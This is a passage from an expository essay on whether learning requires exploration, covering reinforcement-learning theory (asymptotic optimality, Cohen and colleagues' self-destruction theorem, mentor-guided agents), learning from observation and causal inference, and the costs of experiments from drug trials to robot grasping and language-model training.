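Inq's result seems to contradict a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter, but their theorem covers only policies that involve no chance. They proved that no such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discounting is computable. In the first environment of their proof, pressing "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing "down" gives nothing, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must at some point stop pressing "down" for long stretches. The second environment is the same up to that point,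 but afterwards a long enough stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further press of "down". The agent never discovers this and continues to get at most 1/2, although the best policy has a value of at least 3/4.

The argument does not apply to Inq because no such date exists for it. Its probability of starting a long stretch of exploration shrinks towards zero, but it continues to start new ones indefinitely. An agent that explored with probability $1/n$ at step $n$ would behave similarly, because the probability shrinks towards zero but the expected number of explorations grows without limit.

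Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no deterministic policy that a computer can carry out is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because an environment could run the agent's program and reward only the actions the agent doesn't take. For one form of discounting, in which the agent's horizon (how far ahead it looks) grows in proportion to its age, they proved that no deterministic policy meets this standard, whether or not a computer could carry it out, because any exploration long enough to be useful would take up too much of the agent's life.

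### Trying everything, including the fatal

Like Kearns and Singh's guarantee, both standards compare an agent only with the best policy from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can therefore be optimal under their definitions even if it enters a "hell" it can't leave. Such a place, which permanently lowers the agent's reward, is usually called a *trap*. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could become weakly asymptotically optimal just by entering traps where the best policy is easy to find. They add that BayesExp has to explore even when, by its own estimates, doing so is very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

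Cohen and colleagues went further and proved that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be unable to avoid destruction unless it loses the ability to destroy itself. Their proof assumes that nothing the agent does in the true environment leads to near-maximal rewards forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption. If the highest possible value is 1, the agent's value must eventually stay below some fixed number less than 1. The agent can still get the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it also keeps getting lower ones.

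The main step is a lemma called "Try Everything", which is proved by contradiction. If a situation keeps recurring and a computer program could recognise it, then a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, infinitely often, follow each policy that a computer could carry out, starting from that situation and continuing for any given number of steps.

1. Suppose the agent tries something seven times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity.
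2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that an eighth try brings the maximum reward for ever. This environment is also computable, so the agent has to do well there too.
3. Since the agent never makes an eighth try, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves in the same way.
4. In the second environment, an eighth try would be worth 1 at every opportunity. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's actual value stays below 1 by some margin, so the shortfall never shrinks to zero. The agent therefore isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

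The same argument applies after eight tries, or after eight million.

Suppose that whenever a certain situation recurs, the agent can take an action that causes some event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent will take that action again and again. The probability that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. If the situation keeps recurring forever, the attempts never end, so the event happens with probability 1.

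Every event, including the agent's own destruction, therefore either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. The theorem holds whether it means that all future rewards are zero or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The event might remain possible, but opportunities for it can't keep arising at a steady rate.

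Losing the ability to destroy itself can be bad for an agent, depending on its situation. A chess program can't destroy itself, and we wouldn't call it disabled because of that. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person or an autopilot could lose this ability only by losing many others. For example, someone who can't hurt himself can't drive a car or use a kitchen knife.

The theorem sets no time limit, so such an agent might survive for a very long time. It also applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment, however far-fetched. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, and if it survived, it would have to keep jumping. Cohen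 and colleagues therefore think it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that more exploration isn't worth the risk.

### When every mistake can be undone

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent in such an environment loses some time and reward when it makes a mistake, but it can always recover, so it can safely try everything.

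The chain of 20 rooms is ergodic because a wrong door only takes the agent back to the first room. If every wrong door led to a bottomless pit instead, memory wouldn't help, because the agent couldn't use what it learned from a mistake. An agent with no idea which doors are right would reach the prize with a probability of one in 1,048,576. Even if only one of the 20 wrong doors had a pit behind it, the agent would fall in half the time.

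Optimism is dangerous here. R-max assumes that any untried door leads to the highest possible reward, so it would go through the rooms even if it could earn a good reward by staying in the first one. Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed to have low regret in ergodic environments are known to fall into traps in environments that have them. Low regret is a much more demanding standard than asymptotic optimality because it compares the agent with what it could have achieved from the beginning. Their theorem shows that even asymptotic optimality leads to destruction or incapacity.

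They compare the assumption of ergodicity with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. If real noise has a somewhat different shape, an algorithm often does only a little worse. But if an agent explores as though it could undo every mistake, a single mistake it can't undo may destroy it.

### Letting a mentor take the risks

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor, which could be a person or another program that people already trust. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. It is more likely to let the mentor choose when it expects to learn more from watching, whether about the environment or about how the mentor behaves.

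They proved that the probability of Mentee handing over control goes to zero and that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The argument is similar to the one for BayesExp and Inq. Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot from the mentor forever. Once it can predict the results of the mentor's policy, it will do at least as well as that policy, because it would switch if it predicted that the mentor's policy was better.

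Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents on a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Other squares contained dispensers that gave a reward of 1 about 75% of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than the mentor and the other three agents. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose in about 7% of steps.

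This is a small test with a very helpful mentor. The theorems also assume that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers possible, and that Mentee doesn't look too far ahead. Most importantly, somebody has to choose a mentor who won't cause a disaster. Even then, only the exploration is safe. Mentee can still destroy itself while exploiting if it draws the wrong conclusion about an action the mentor never took. It may also never discover something good that the mentor doesn't try. It can do better than the mentor, as it did on the grid, but the theorem guarantees only that it will do about as well.

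Vanessa Kosoy's work on delegative learning, in which an agent can also hand decisions to a mentor, gives a stronger guarantee in a simpler setting. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the environment has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. Its total regret is then finite, so it eventually performs as well as if it had known the environment from the start. This approach can't work in AIXI's setting, where the agent never sees the mentor act in the same situation twice.

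Benjamin Plaut and colleagues (2025) assume instead that an agent can apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. They prove that if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask for help less and less often while its average loss per step shrinks to zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. They also show that without a condition of this kind, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

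A mentor could also watch the agent and step in before it does something dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than Mentee's method if the mentor can recognise the danger in time, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated or unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent started on one.

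Other researchers have tried to make exploration safe without a mentor. An agent can practise in a simulator, as driving programs do, but somebody must already know enough about the dangers to simulate them. An agent can also take only actions it can probably undo. It must then judge in advance which actions those are, and it will never discover anything that can be reached only through an irreversible one.

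Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to parents, who try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic. A child may break an arm while exploring but mustn't break her neck, and by the time she is on her own, she should know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. Parents know many of these dangers because somebody else got hurt. A mentor can protect the learner in the same way, but only from dangers that someone has already discovered.

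## What can be learned without exploring

A learner that leaves the risks to a mentor learns by watching. George3d6's first premise was that learning requires exploring, and his conclusion about superhuman learners assumes that thinking can't replace new trials. An ideal observer is a problem for both claims, because it can learn to predict any source that follows a computable rule without acting on it. But observers often can't learn by watching what would happen if somebody acted differently, and for that they usually depend on records of what other people have tried.

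### How fast an ideal observer learns

Suppose a hidden program 1,000 bits long produces an endless string of 0s and 1s, and an observer has to predict each digit before seeing it. Like AIXI, Solomonoff's predictor gives shorter programs more weight and drops any program that gets a digit wrong. The probability it assigns to a digit is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that output that digit next.

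Whenever the predictor gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below $2^{-1000}$, the weight of the true program, which is never eliminated. So this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the string is.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a more general bound, which also covers sources that involve chance. As Hutter states it, up to an additive constant,

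$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) \;\approx\; 0.35\,K(\mu).$$

Here $\mu(0 \mid x_{<t})$ is the true probability that the next digit is 0, given the digits so far, and $\xi(0 \mid x_{<t})$ is the predictor's estimate of it. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities, and $\mathbf{E}$ denotes the average over the strings the source might produce. For a source of 1,000 bits, the squared errors add up to at most about 347 over all time. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives twice this constant, because it adds up the errors for both digits.)

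With a total of 347, the predictor's estimate can be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 digits on average, and by more than 0.5 on at most about 1,400, however long the sequence is. The bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. A source can be monotonous for a million digits and then change its behaviour, and the predictor may make most of its errors after the change.

Hutter also gives a bound for an observer who has to act on its predictions, for example by betting on each digit. If somebody who knew the true probabilities would make $L$ wrong guesses on average, the universal predictor makes at most

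$$2\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}$$

more. With a source of 1,000 bits and a million unavoidable mistakes, that is about 54,000 extra, or 5%.

None of this requires exploration, because the bets don't affect the digits. When actions do affect what comes next, the predictions are sure to converge only for the actions the agent takes, which is why the agent with the lever never corrected its mistake. Leike proved a general version of this convergence in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). No bound like Solomonoff's limits the reward an acting agent loses, because it may be unable to undo its first uninformed choice.

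If a hospital treats every patient with drug A, an observer with all its records will learn to predict who recovers. But two programs can make the same predictions about drug A even if one predicts that drug B cures everyone and the other that it kills everyone. Both fit the records equally well, so more records of the same kind will never change the odds between them.

If A and B are similar molecules, though, a short program that describes the chemistry of both may explain the records better than one that treats each drug separately, and that program will make a definite prediction about B. So the premise depends on how much existing observations reveal about untried options.

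### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, thinks an agent can learn an enormous amount from observation alone. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim one at a time, about once a second. When the flickering stops after a month and a half, astronomers have recorded 4,194,304 bits.

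Nobody can reply to the senders or run an experiment on them. The digits form a grid of 512 columns by 256 rows, with 32 digits in each cell. After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a system like the Game of Life. To avoid theories that only fit the data in hindsight, researchers show gifted students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

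Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the leading automata would have produced. Physicists have to revise their equations after the third grid, but by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claimed that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It would need at least three frames to learn anything about gravity, because two positions give only a speed and a third is needed to show that the speed is changing. He accepted that, on average, one more bit of evidence can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thought this theoretical limit was far beyond anything a civilisation of physicists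 would reach.

A computational physicist who posts as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the claim about the apple is wrong, or at least misleading. Some arithmetic supports this. A webcam takes about 30 frames a second, so an apple that starts at rest falls about 2.2 centimetres between the first frame and the third. General relativity corrects Newton's theory by less than one part in a billion near the Earth's surface. Over 2.2 centimetres, the correction is less than the width of an atom, which no webcam can detect.

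If the program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, it starts out $2^{100}$ times less credible, and footage that both theories fit equally well doesn't change that ratio. Yudkowsky did say that relativity might not be the dominant hypothesis. But an ideal reasoner of this kind considers every computable theory before it sees the first frame, so considering relativity isn't much of an achievement. To rely on relativity, it would need observations for which Newton's theory makes noticeably different predictions.

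The story is weak evidence, since its author could decide how easy the aliens' physics would be to work out. Its ending also partly supports George3d6's view, because people still rely on experiments that somebody had to do. Once they get access to the aliens' network, they read a handful of physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had.

### Knowing the rules of the game

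Another LessWrong post, Thane Ruthenis's *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, argues more carefully against the view that some skills can come only from trial and error. In his account, a rule of thumb records which actions tend to achieve a goal in some environment, so anyone who knows the goal and the structure of the environment already has the information needed to work out the rule without practice.

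Ruthenis's example is noughts and crosses. Somebody who has just learned the rules can see, without playing a game, that the centre square is a good first move, because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of a side on two. He admitted that this reasoning finds only a pretty good move, and that in real life nobody gives us the rules. Practice is often the easiest way to discover them. But he thought people confuse needing to know the structure with needing hands-on experience, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at working things out in the abstract.

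One commenter called this a straw man, because people who stress experience don't claim that theory is useless, only that it has to be tested against reality at some point. The commenter also noted that the post gave no example of a major technology that engineers developed without trying things out. Ruthenis conceded that he should have discussed how a learner finds the structure when it is hidden. He suggested that a rocket designer could in principle get the first full-size rocket right by doing small experiments on the underlying physics, many of which wouldn't involve rockets. Nobody works this way, because it would cost too much.

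Ruthenis makes a good argument against the idea that practice has some special power of its own. The argument does little to weaken premise 1, because his rocket designer still runs experiments, though smaller ones and on different things.

### The unknown pinball table

Another commenter under Ruthenis's post offered the counterexample of a player who must play a real pinball machine expertly on the first attempt, having seen only a photograph of it. The machine has worn bumpers and small irregularities in its surface. However intelligent the player is, the photograph doesn't show how the ball will bounce off a worn bumper. In Yudkowsky's terms, a bit of evidence is worthless if it has no correlation with what the player wants to know.

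The commenter didn't think the player would need the thousands of games a person plays to get good. It could roll the ball across every part of the table from a few directions and hit each bumper at several angles, filming the results. It might avoid playing altogether by scanning the table with sensors. Either way, somebody has to go to the table and collect new data.

Ruthenis replied that nanotechnology, which both had in mind, is different. Existing data contain nothing about the wear on one particular table, but the laws of physics are much simpler than the table and affect everything, so all data carry some evidence about them. He also thought the sensors supported his view, because they reveal the table's structure without practice at the game.

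Both of them have a point, and the difference between laws and particulars explains most of the disagreement. A learner may be able to get general laws from a small amount of evidence of almost any kind. It can't get the condition of one table, one patient's tumour or one company's accounts without evidence that depends on that table, tumour or company. Many of the questions George3d6 cared about, such as how to cure a cancer, involve both. (Ruthenis's claim that existing data already settle how to build nanotechnology is also only a guess, as he more or less acknowledged.)

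Even with a perfectly measured pinball table, a forecaster could not predict the ball's path for long. Pinball is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. If each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by five, an error of a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom, grows to about 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the pinball example and argues that no amount of intelligence can overcome this kind of limit.

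That argument supports premise 1 less than it may seem to, because exploring doesn't remove the limit either. A player who has had the pinball machine for years can't predict the twentieth bounce any better than a newcomer can. But she can watch the ball and use the flippers to correct errors before they grow. She needs information during the game, but none of it has to come from an experiment.

### Calculation in place of trials

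If a learner knows the relevant laws and the starting conditions, it can simulate a trial instead of running it. George3d6 doubted this would work in medicine, because he thought that in 2019 a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars could at best simulate a few nanoseconds of a single medium-sized gene's behavior.

Computers have improved since then, but the obstacle he described remains. A single high-end graphics card can now simulate about a million atoms, enough for a very small virus in water, at about 100 nanoseconds per day of computing. At that rate, simulating a millisecond takes about 27 years and simulating a second takes about 27,000. Machines built specially for this run hundreds of times faster, but a human cell contains roughly 100 million times as many atoms as the virus simulation, and a cancer drug works over weeks.

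Adding processors speeds up a molecular simulation only to a point. Atoms in a molecule vibrate so fast that the program has to recalculate all the forces every few femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond), so simulating a millisecond takes hundreds of billions of steps. Processors can share the work within a step, but the steps have to run in order because each one starts from the result of the one before.

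These simulations also simplify the physics, because the exact equations are much harder to solve. If a program allows only ten values for each of the three coordinates of an electron's position, it needs 1,000 numbers to describe one electron. But electrons influence one another, so the program has to describe them together. It needs a million numbers for two electrons and $10^{30}$ for the ten in a water molecule.

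Chemists use approximations to calculate the properties of materials. In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), titotal argued that the errors in these approximations limit what even a superintelligence could design by calculation alone. A semiconductor's behavior depends on its band gap, the energy an electron needs to move freely through the material. For example, the simplest widely used methods put silicon's band gap at about half the measured value. Better methods exist, but chemists learned which ones to trust by comparing their results with measurements.

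The commenter who proposed the pinball table took this to mean that building something small and testing it often takes fewer resources than simulating it. He also suggested that a very capable machine might need fewer experiments if it built a library of small structures, measured each one, and used the results to predict the behaviour of many others that nobody has built. It would still have to run some experiments, but it would learn far more from each.

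AIXI has unlimited computation, but whether a real learner should think or test depends on the resources each takes. A better algorithm or a faster computer lets the learner replace more trials with computation, so George3d6's first premise was closer to true in 2019 than it will be when simulation takes few resources.

### When watching can't separate cause from effect

Sometimes unlimited computation and data still aren't enough, because different worlds would produce exactly the same observations. Suppose half of the mice in a colony carry a certain gut bacterium, and 80% of those mice are obese, compared with 20% of the others. The bacterium may cause obesity, obesity may let the bacterium grow, or a third factor, such as an inherited gene, may cause both.

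With suitable numbers, all three explanations predict the same percentages, however many mice we watch. Their predictions differ after an *intervention*, which means setting a variable ourselves instead of observing its value.

| Explanation | Obese among carriers, if we only watch | Obese after we give every mouse the bacterium | Carriers after we make every mouse obese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium causes obesity | 80% | 80% | 50% |
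| Obesity lets the bacterium grow | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A gene causes both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

If a researcher gives the bacterium to mice chosen at random, their genes and weight no longer affect which mice carry it. About 50 mice are then enough to tell 80% from 50% with an error rate of 1%. Without intervening, she could not tell the two apart even by watching a billion mice.

Observation does settle the direction of causation in some cases. It can do so when two variables are unrelated to each other but both are related to a third. For example, rain and a sprinkler on a timer may be unrelated, though both are associated with wet grass. Wet grass can't be the cause of both, because rain and the sprinkler would then tend to occur together. The order of events and knowledge of the mechanism from other sources can also help. An ideal observer would use all such clues, but they may not be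 available.

Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out in 2005 how many experiments it takes, in the worst case, to find all the causal relations among a set of variables. With 100 variables, researchers need 99 experiments if each sets only one variable. At least one variable in every pair has to be set in some experiment, so the researchers can leave out only one variable. If each experiment can set any number of variables at random and independently, seven experiments are enough.

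Seven experiments can replace 99 if the researchers give each variable a different seven-digit binary number, excluding 1111111. There are 127 such numbers, which is more than enough. In the first experiment, the researchers set every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment sets one of them and leaves the other free to respond. Excluding 1111111 ensures that each variable is also free in at least one experiment, which lets the researchers check for an influence in the opposite direction.

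These counts assume that the researchers have measured every common cause of the variables, so there is no hidden cause like the gene. They also assume that no variable influences itself through a loop, and that no two influences cancel out so exactly that they can't be seen in the data. Each "experiment" has to include enough repetitions to average out chance, which may take thousands of mice. If these assumptions fail, seven experiments may not be enough.

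This is the strongest case for Premise 1. A more intelligent learner can choose better combinations of variables to set, which may cut the work by a factor of about 14. But in the worst case, it can't eliminate all seven experiments.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Somebody has to intervene, but it doesn't have to be the learner. A student can learn what the bacterium does just by reading the report of the mouse experiment, because the researcher chose at random which mice would get the bacterium. A learner can therefore use records of experiments to answer causal questions that it couldn't answer from records of untouched mice. It still has to trust the report, and it can learn only about the questions somebody chose to investigate.

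Ruthenis's example of learning from existing data was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. He argued that its success showed how much information the available data had contained that nobody had managed to extract. He was right, since in 2020 AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, which researchers had been trying to do for decades.

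AlphaFold saved researchers many experiments, but it depended on many that others had already done. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. Many of those structures had taken months or years of work. Testing AlphaFold also required new measurements. The organisers of the 2020 test asked for predictions of structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published.

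In September 2026 a dispute broke out over how much an AI system had discovered by itself from records of this kind. Anthropic announced that its AI model, Claude, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how the researchers set copies of Claude to search a collection of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

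About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours to narrow some 3,500 enzymes to the 20 most interesting, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One copy noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA beside an odd-looking enzyme, with each unit about 200 letters long. Yoon and colleagues argue that standard search programs miss such patterns because they look only for features listed in advance.

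A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Mestre feared his work had become training data. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

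Mestre has said he can't tell whether Claude drew on his research. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reports that he also objected to the word "autonomous" because Anthropic had given Claude a narrow problem and data that experts had already prepared. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work. The company accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and its claim is about the pattern beside it.

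Anthropic says Claude found the pattern by examining existing data more thoroughly than anybody had time to, while Mestre suspects it also had his notes. Either way, Claude relied on other people's work. Scientists had collected the DNA from seawater, soil and other places and sequenced it. The evidence that the pattern is active during an infection came from a 2022 experiment, and The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mestre's group had analysed the same data.

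The search didn't reveal what the system does, and finding out will take laboratory work. Anthropic's chief executive suspected it might be able to edit genes, but nobody has yet shown that it can. Outside scientists told Scripps News the results were interesting but preliminary.

Anthropic's next search included some of that work. It concerned vaults, hollow barrel-shaped particles that occur by the thousand in human cells and whose purpose is unknown. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein, and found candidates in 29 large groups of bacteria and in some viruses. They then put candidate genes into *E. coli*. Fifteen of the genes produced protein that the researchers could purify, and seven of those proteins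 assembled into vault-like particles.

The biochemist Edward Marcotte, who wasn't involved, told reporters that the matches in the database weren't surprising because earlier research had pointed to them. He thought the real advance was the experiment that showed the particles forming. The other eight proteins may still form vaults in their own cells, but an experiment in *E. coli* can't show this. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults in 1986 and now advises the project, said the new results don't explain what vaults are for, which remains the main question.

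## What trials cost in time, money and energy

Real discoveries have cost both far less and far more than the few hundred million dollars that George3d6 guessed. Physicists spent billions to find a single particle. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős with $47 of computing.

### Four discoveries and their prices

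| Discovery | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Higgs boson, a particle predicted in the 1960s (2012) | About 4.3 billion Swiss francs | CERN's own spending on building the Large Hadron Collider |
| Gravitational waves, ripples in space (2015) | About $1.1 billion | US government spending on the LIGO detectors over 40 years |
| A cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saves lives in severe Covid-19 (2020) | £2.1 million | The first grant for the British RECOVERY trial |
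| A conjecture of Erdős is false (2026) | $47 | Computing for the cheapest successful attempt |

The four cost over a billion dollars on average, but two of them cost less than three million. George3d6's figure is too low for the two expensive ones and far too high for the other two.

An average also depends on how we divide up the cost of shared equipment. LIGO and its partner detectors had picked up about 300 signals by 2025. If we divide the $1.1 billion equipment cost equally among them, each signal cost less than $4 million, plus running costs. But detecting the first signal required far more than $4 million, because the equipment had to be built first.

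Failed trials also add to the cost of each success. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues (2016) estimated that each new drug that reaches the American market costs companies $2.6 billion. They spend about $1.4 billion of this directly, much of it on drugs that fail, since only about 12% of those that enter human trials win approval. The other $1.2 billion, almost half of the estimate, is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Olivier Wouters and colleagues (2020) used public accounts instead of companies' confidential data and found a mean of $1.3 billion and a median of $985 million.

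Thomas Moore and colleagues (2020) estimated the cost of 225 trials of new drugs and found a median of about $41,000 per patient. At that price, the 540-patient comparison of drugs that cure 50% and 60% of patients would cost about $22 million. If the better drug cured only 51%, the comparison would need 54,000 patients and cost $2.2 billion. George3d6's figure of a few hundred million dollars would pay for a trial large enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points.

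But the cost per patient can be much lower. The RECOVERY trial had enrolled more than 11,500 patients by June 2020, so its first grant came to less than £200 each. It reported the result for dexamethasone about three months after the first patient joined. The organisers kept the paperwork short, used records that hospitals already collected, and relied on staff who were already treating the patients. The grant didn't pay for those staff, so the true cost was higher. Still, much of the usual cost of a medical trial comes from how people organise it.

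### Millions of games and thousands of grasps

Artificial learners have often needed far more trials than any drug study. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, started with only the rules of Go. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person playing five games a day about 2,700 years. A neural network learned from these games to predict good moves and the eventual winner. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

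OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 in a similar way. Over ten months it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years against itself, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, who had learned the game in a few years. (The match allowed only a small selection of the game's characters.)

Robots could not collect nearly this much experience. Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta (2015) had a robot attempt 50,000 grasps over 700 hours. Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google (2016) used between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time and collected over 800,000 attempts in two months. About half of these grasps were random, and a network trained on the results so far selected the rest. The finished system failed to grasp an object about 18% of the time, compared with 34% for a version that didn't watch its hand as it moved.

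Google's robot arms logged about 3,000 hours of practice in total, equal to four months without a break. Even if 14 arms had run nonstop for ten months, they would have collected less than 12 years of experience, compared with 45,000 years for OpenAI Five.

Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in less than 100 hours, with Waymo's driverless cars, which have logged millions. The comparison makes the teenager look like a slightly faster learner than she is, because the 100 hours exclude the more than fifteen years she has already spent learning how objects move and how other people behave.

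### Why a physical trial costs more

A game on a computer consists entirely of calculations, so the computer can run thousands of games side by side, each faster than a person could play it, and start a new one by overwriting some numbers in its memory. When a program loses a million games of Go, the only equipment that wears is the computer, and it wears very slowly.

A robot has to wait for real objects to move, and as George3d6 put it, "you can't speed up real life". Buying more robots helps, but each one costs money and takes up space. Robots' joints and fingers also wear down. As a result, two arms of the same model gradually behave differently, and a grasp that worked last month may fail today.

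Somebody also has to watch the robot and put things back where they were. Levine and colleagues largely avoided this by having the arms drop each object back into the bin it came from, so people only had to change the objects now and then. Many tasks can't be reset this way. If a robot is learning to crack eggs, every attempt uses up an egg, and somebody has to clean the table. If each reset takes a person 30 seconds, 800,000 attempts require about 6,700 hours of work, or more than three years of a full-time job.

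Developers can move most of the practice into a simulator, but a simulated hand never behaves exactly like a real one. In 2019 OpenAI trained a program to turn a Rubik's Cube with a robotic hand. The program practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulations that varied friction, the size of the cube and many other properties to prepare it for the physical hand and cube. The real hand then completed the moves for the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time.

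By 2025, robots could learn some difficult tasks within a few hours. Jianlan Luo and colleagues (2025) taught robot arms to insert a memory card into a computer's circuit board and to assemble a shelf, among other tasks. A person first demonstrated each task a few times, then watched the robot practise and took over with a hand controller whenever it was about to go wrong. The robot learned from both its own attempts and these corrections. After one to two and a half hours, it succeeded almost every time. Robots that only imitated people, with a similar amount of human help, succeeded about half as often. Luo's robots needed far fewer attempts than Google's arms did, but a person had to supervise the training throughout.

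Others first give robots general experience. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a robot model that had learned from demonstrations and then improved through its own attempts and people's corrections. On the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry, this practice more than doubled the work it completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. The same month, Generalist AI announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of real objects being handled. That is about 31 years of experience, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI Five had.

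### Four cents an answer

Trials in reinforcement learning for language models are cheap, like trials in a simulator, as long as a program can check the answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published unusually detailed figures for its model R1-Zero in 2025. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, mostly in mathematics and programming. A program checked them, and training made the better answers more likely. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

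DeepSeek's training run took 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per chip. That is about four cents per answer, roughly a millionth of the median cost per patient in the drug trials Moore studied.

R1-Zero also depended on pretraining. DeepSeek built it on a model whose final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

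More trials of the same kind eventually stop helping. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how language models improve during reinforcement learning. Performance followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off at a height that depended on the training method. They could predict how a run of 100,000 chip-hours would turn out from its early stages, which lets a developer abandon a poor method before paying for the whole run.

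### A laboratory run by GPT-5

If robots can do laboratory work and a language model can choose the experiments, physical trials may also become cheaper. OpenAI tested this with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, using a method that makes proteins without living cells. The proteins form in a mixture of DNA that encodes them, a cell extract called *lysate*, and many salts, sugars and other chemicals, or *reagents*. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe trying to make one fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible.

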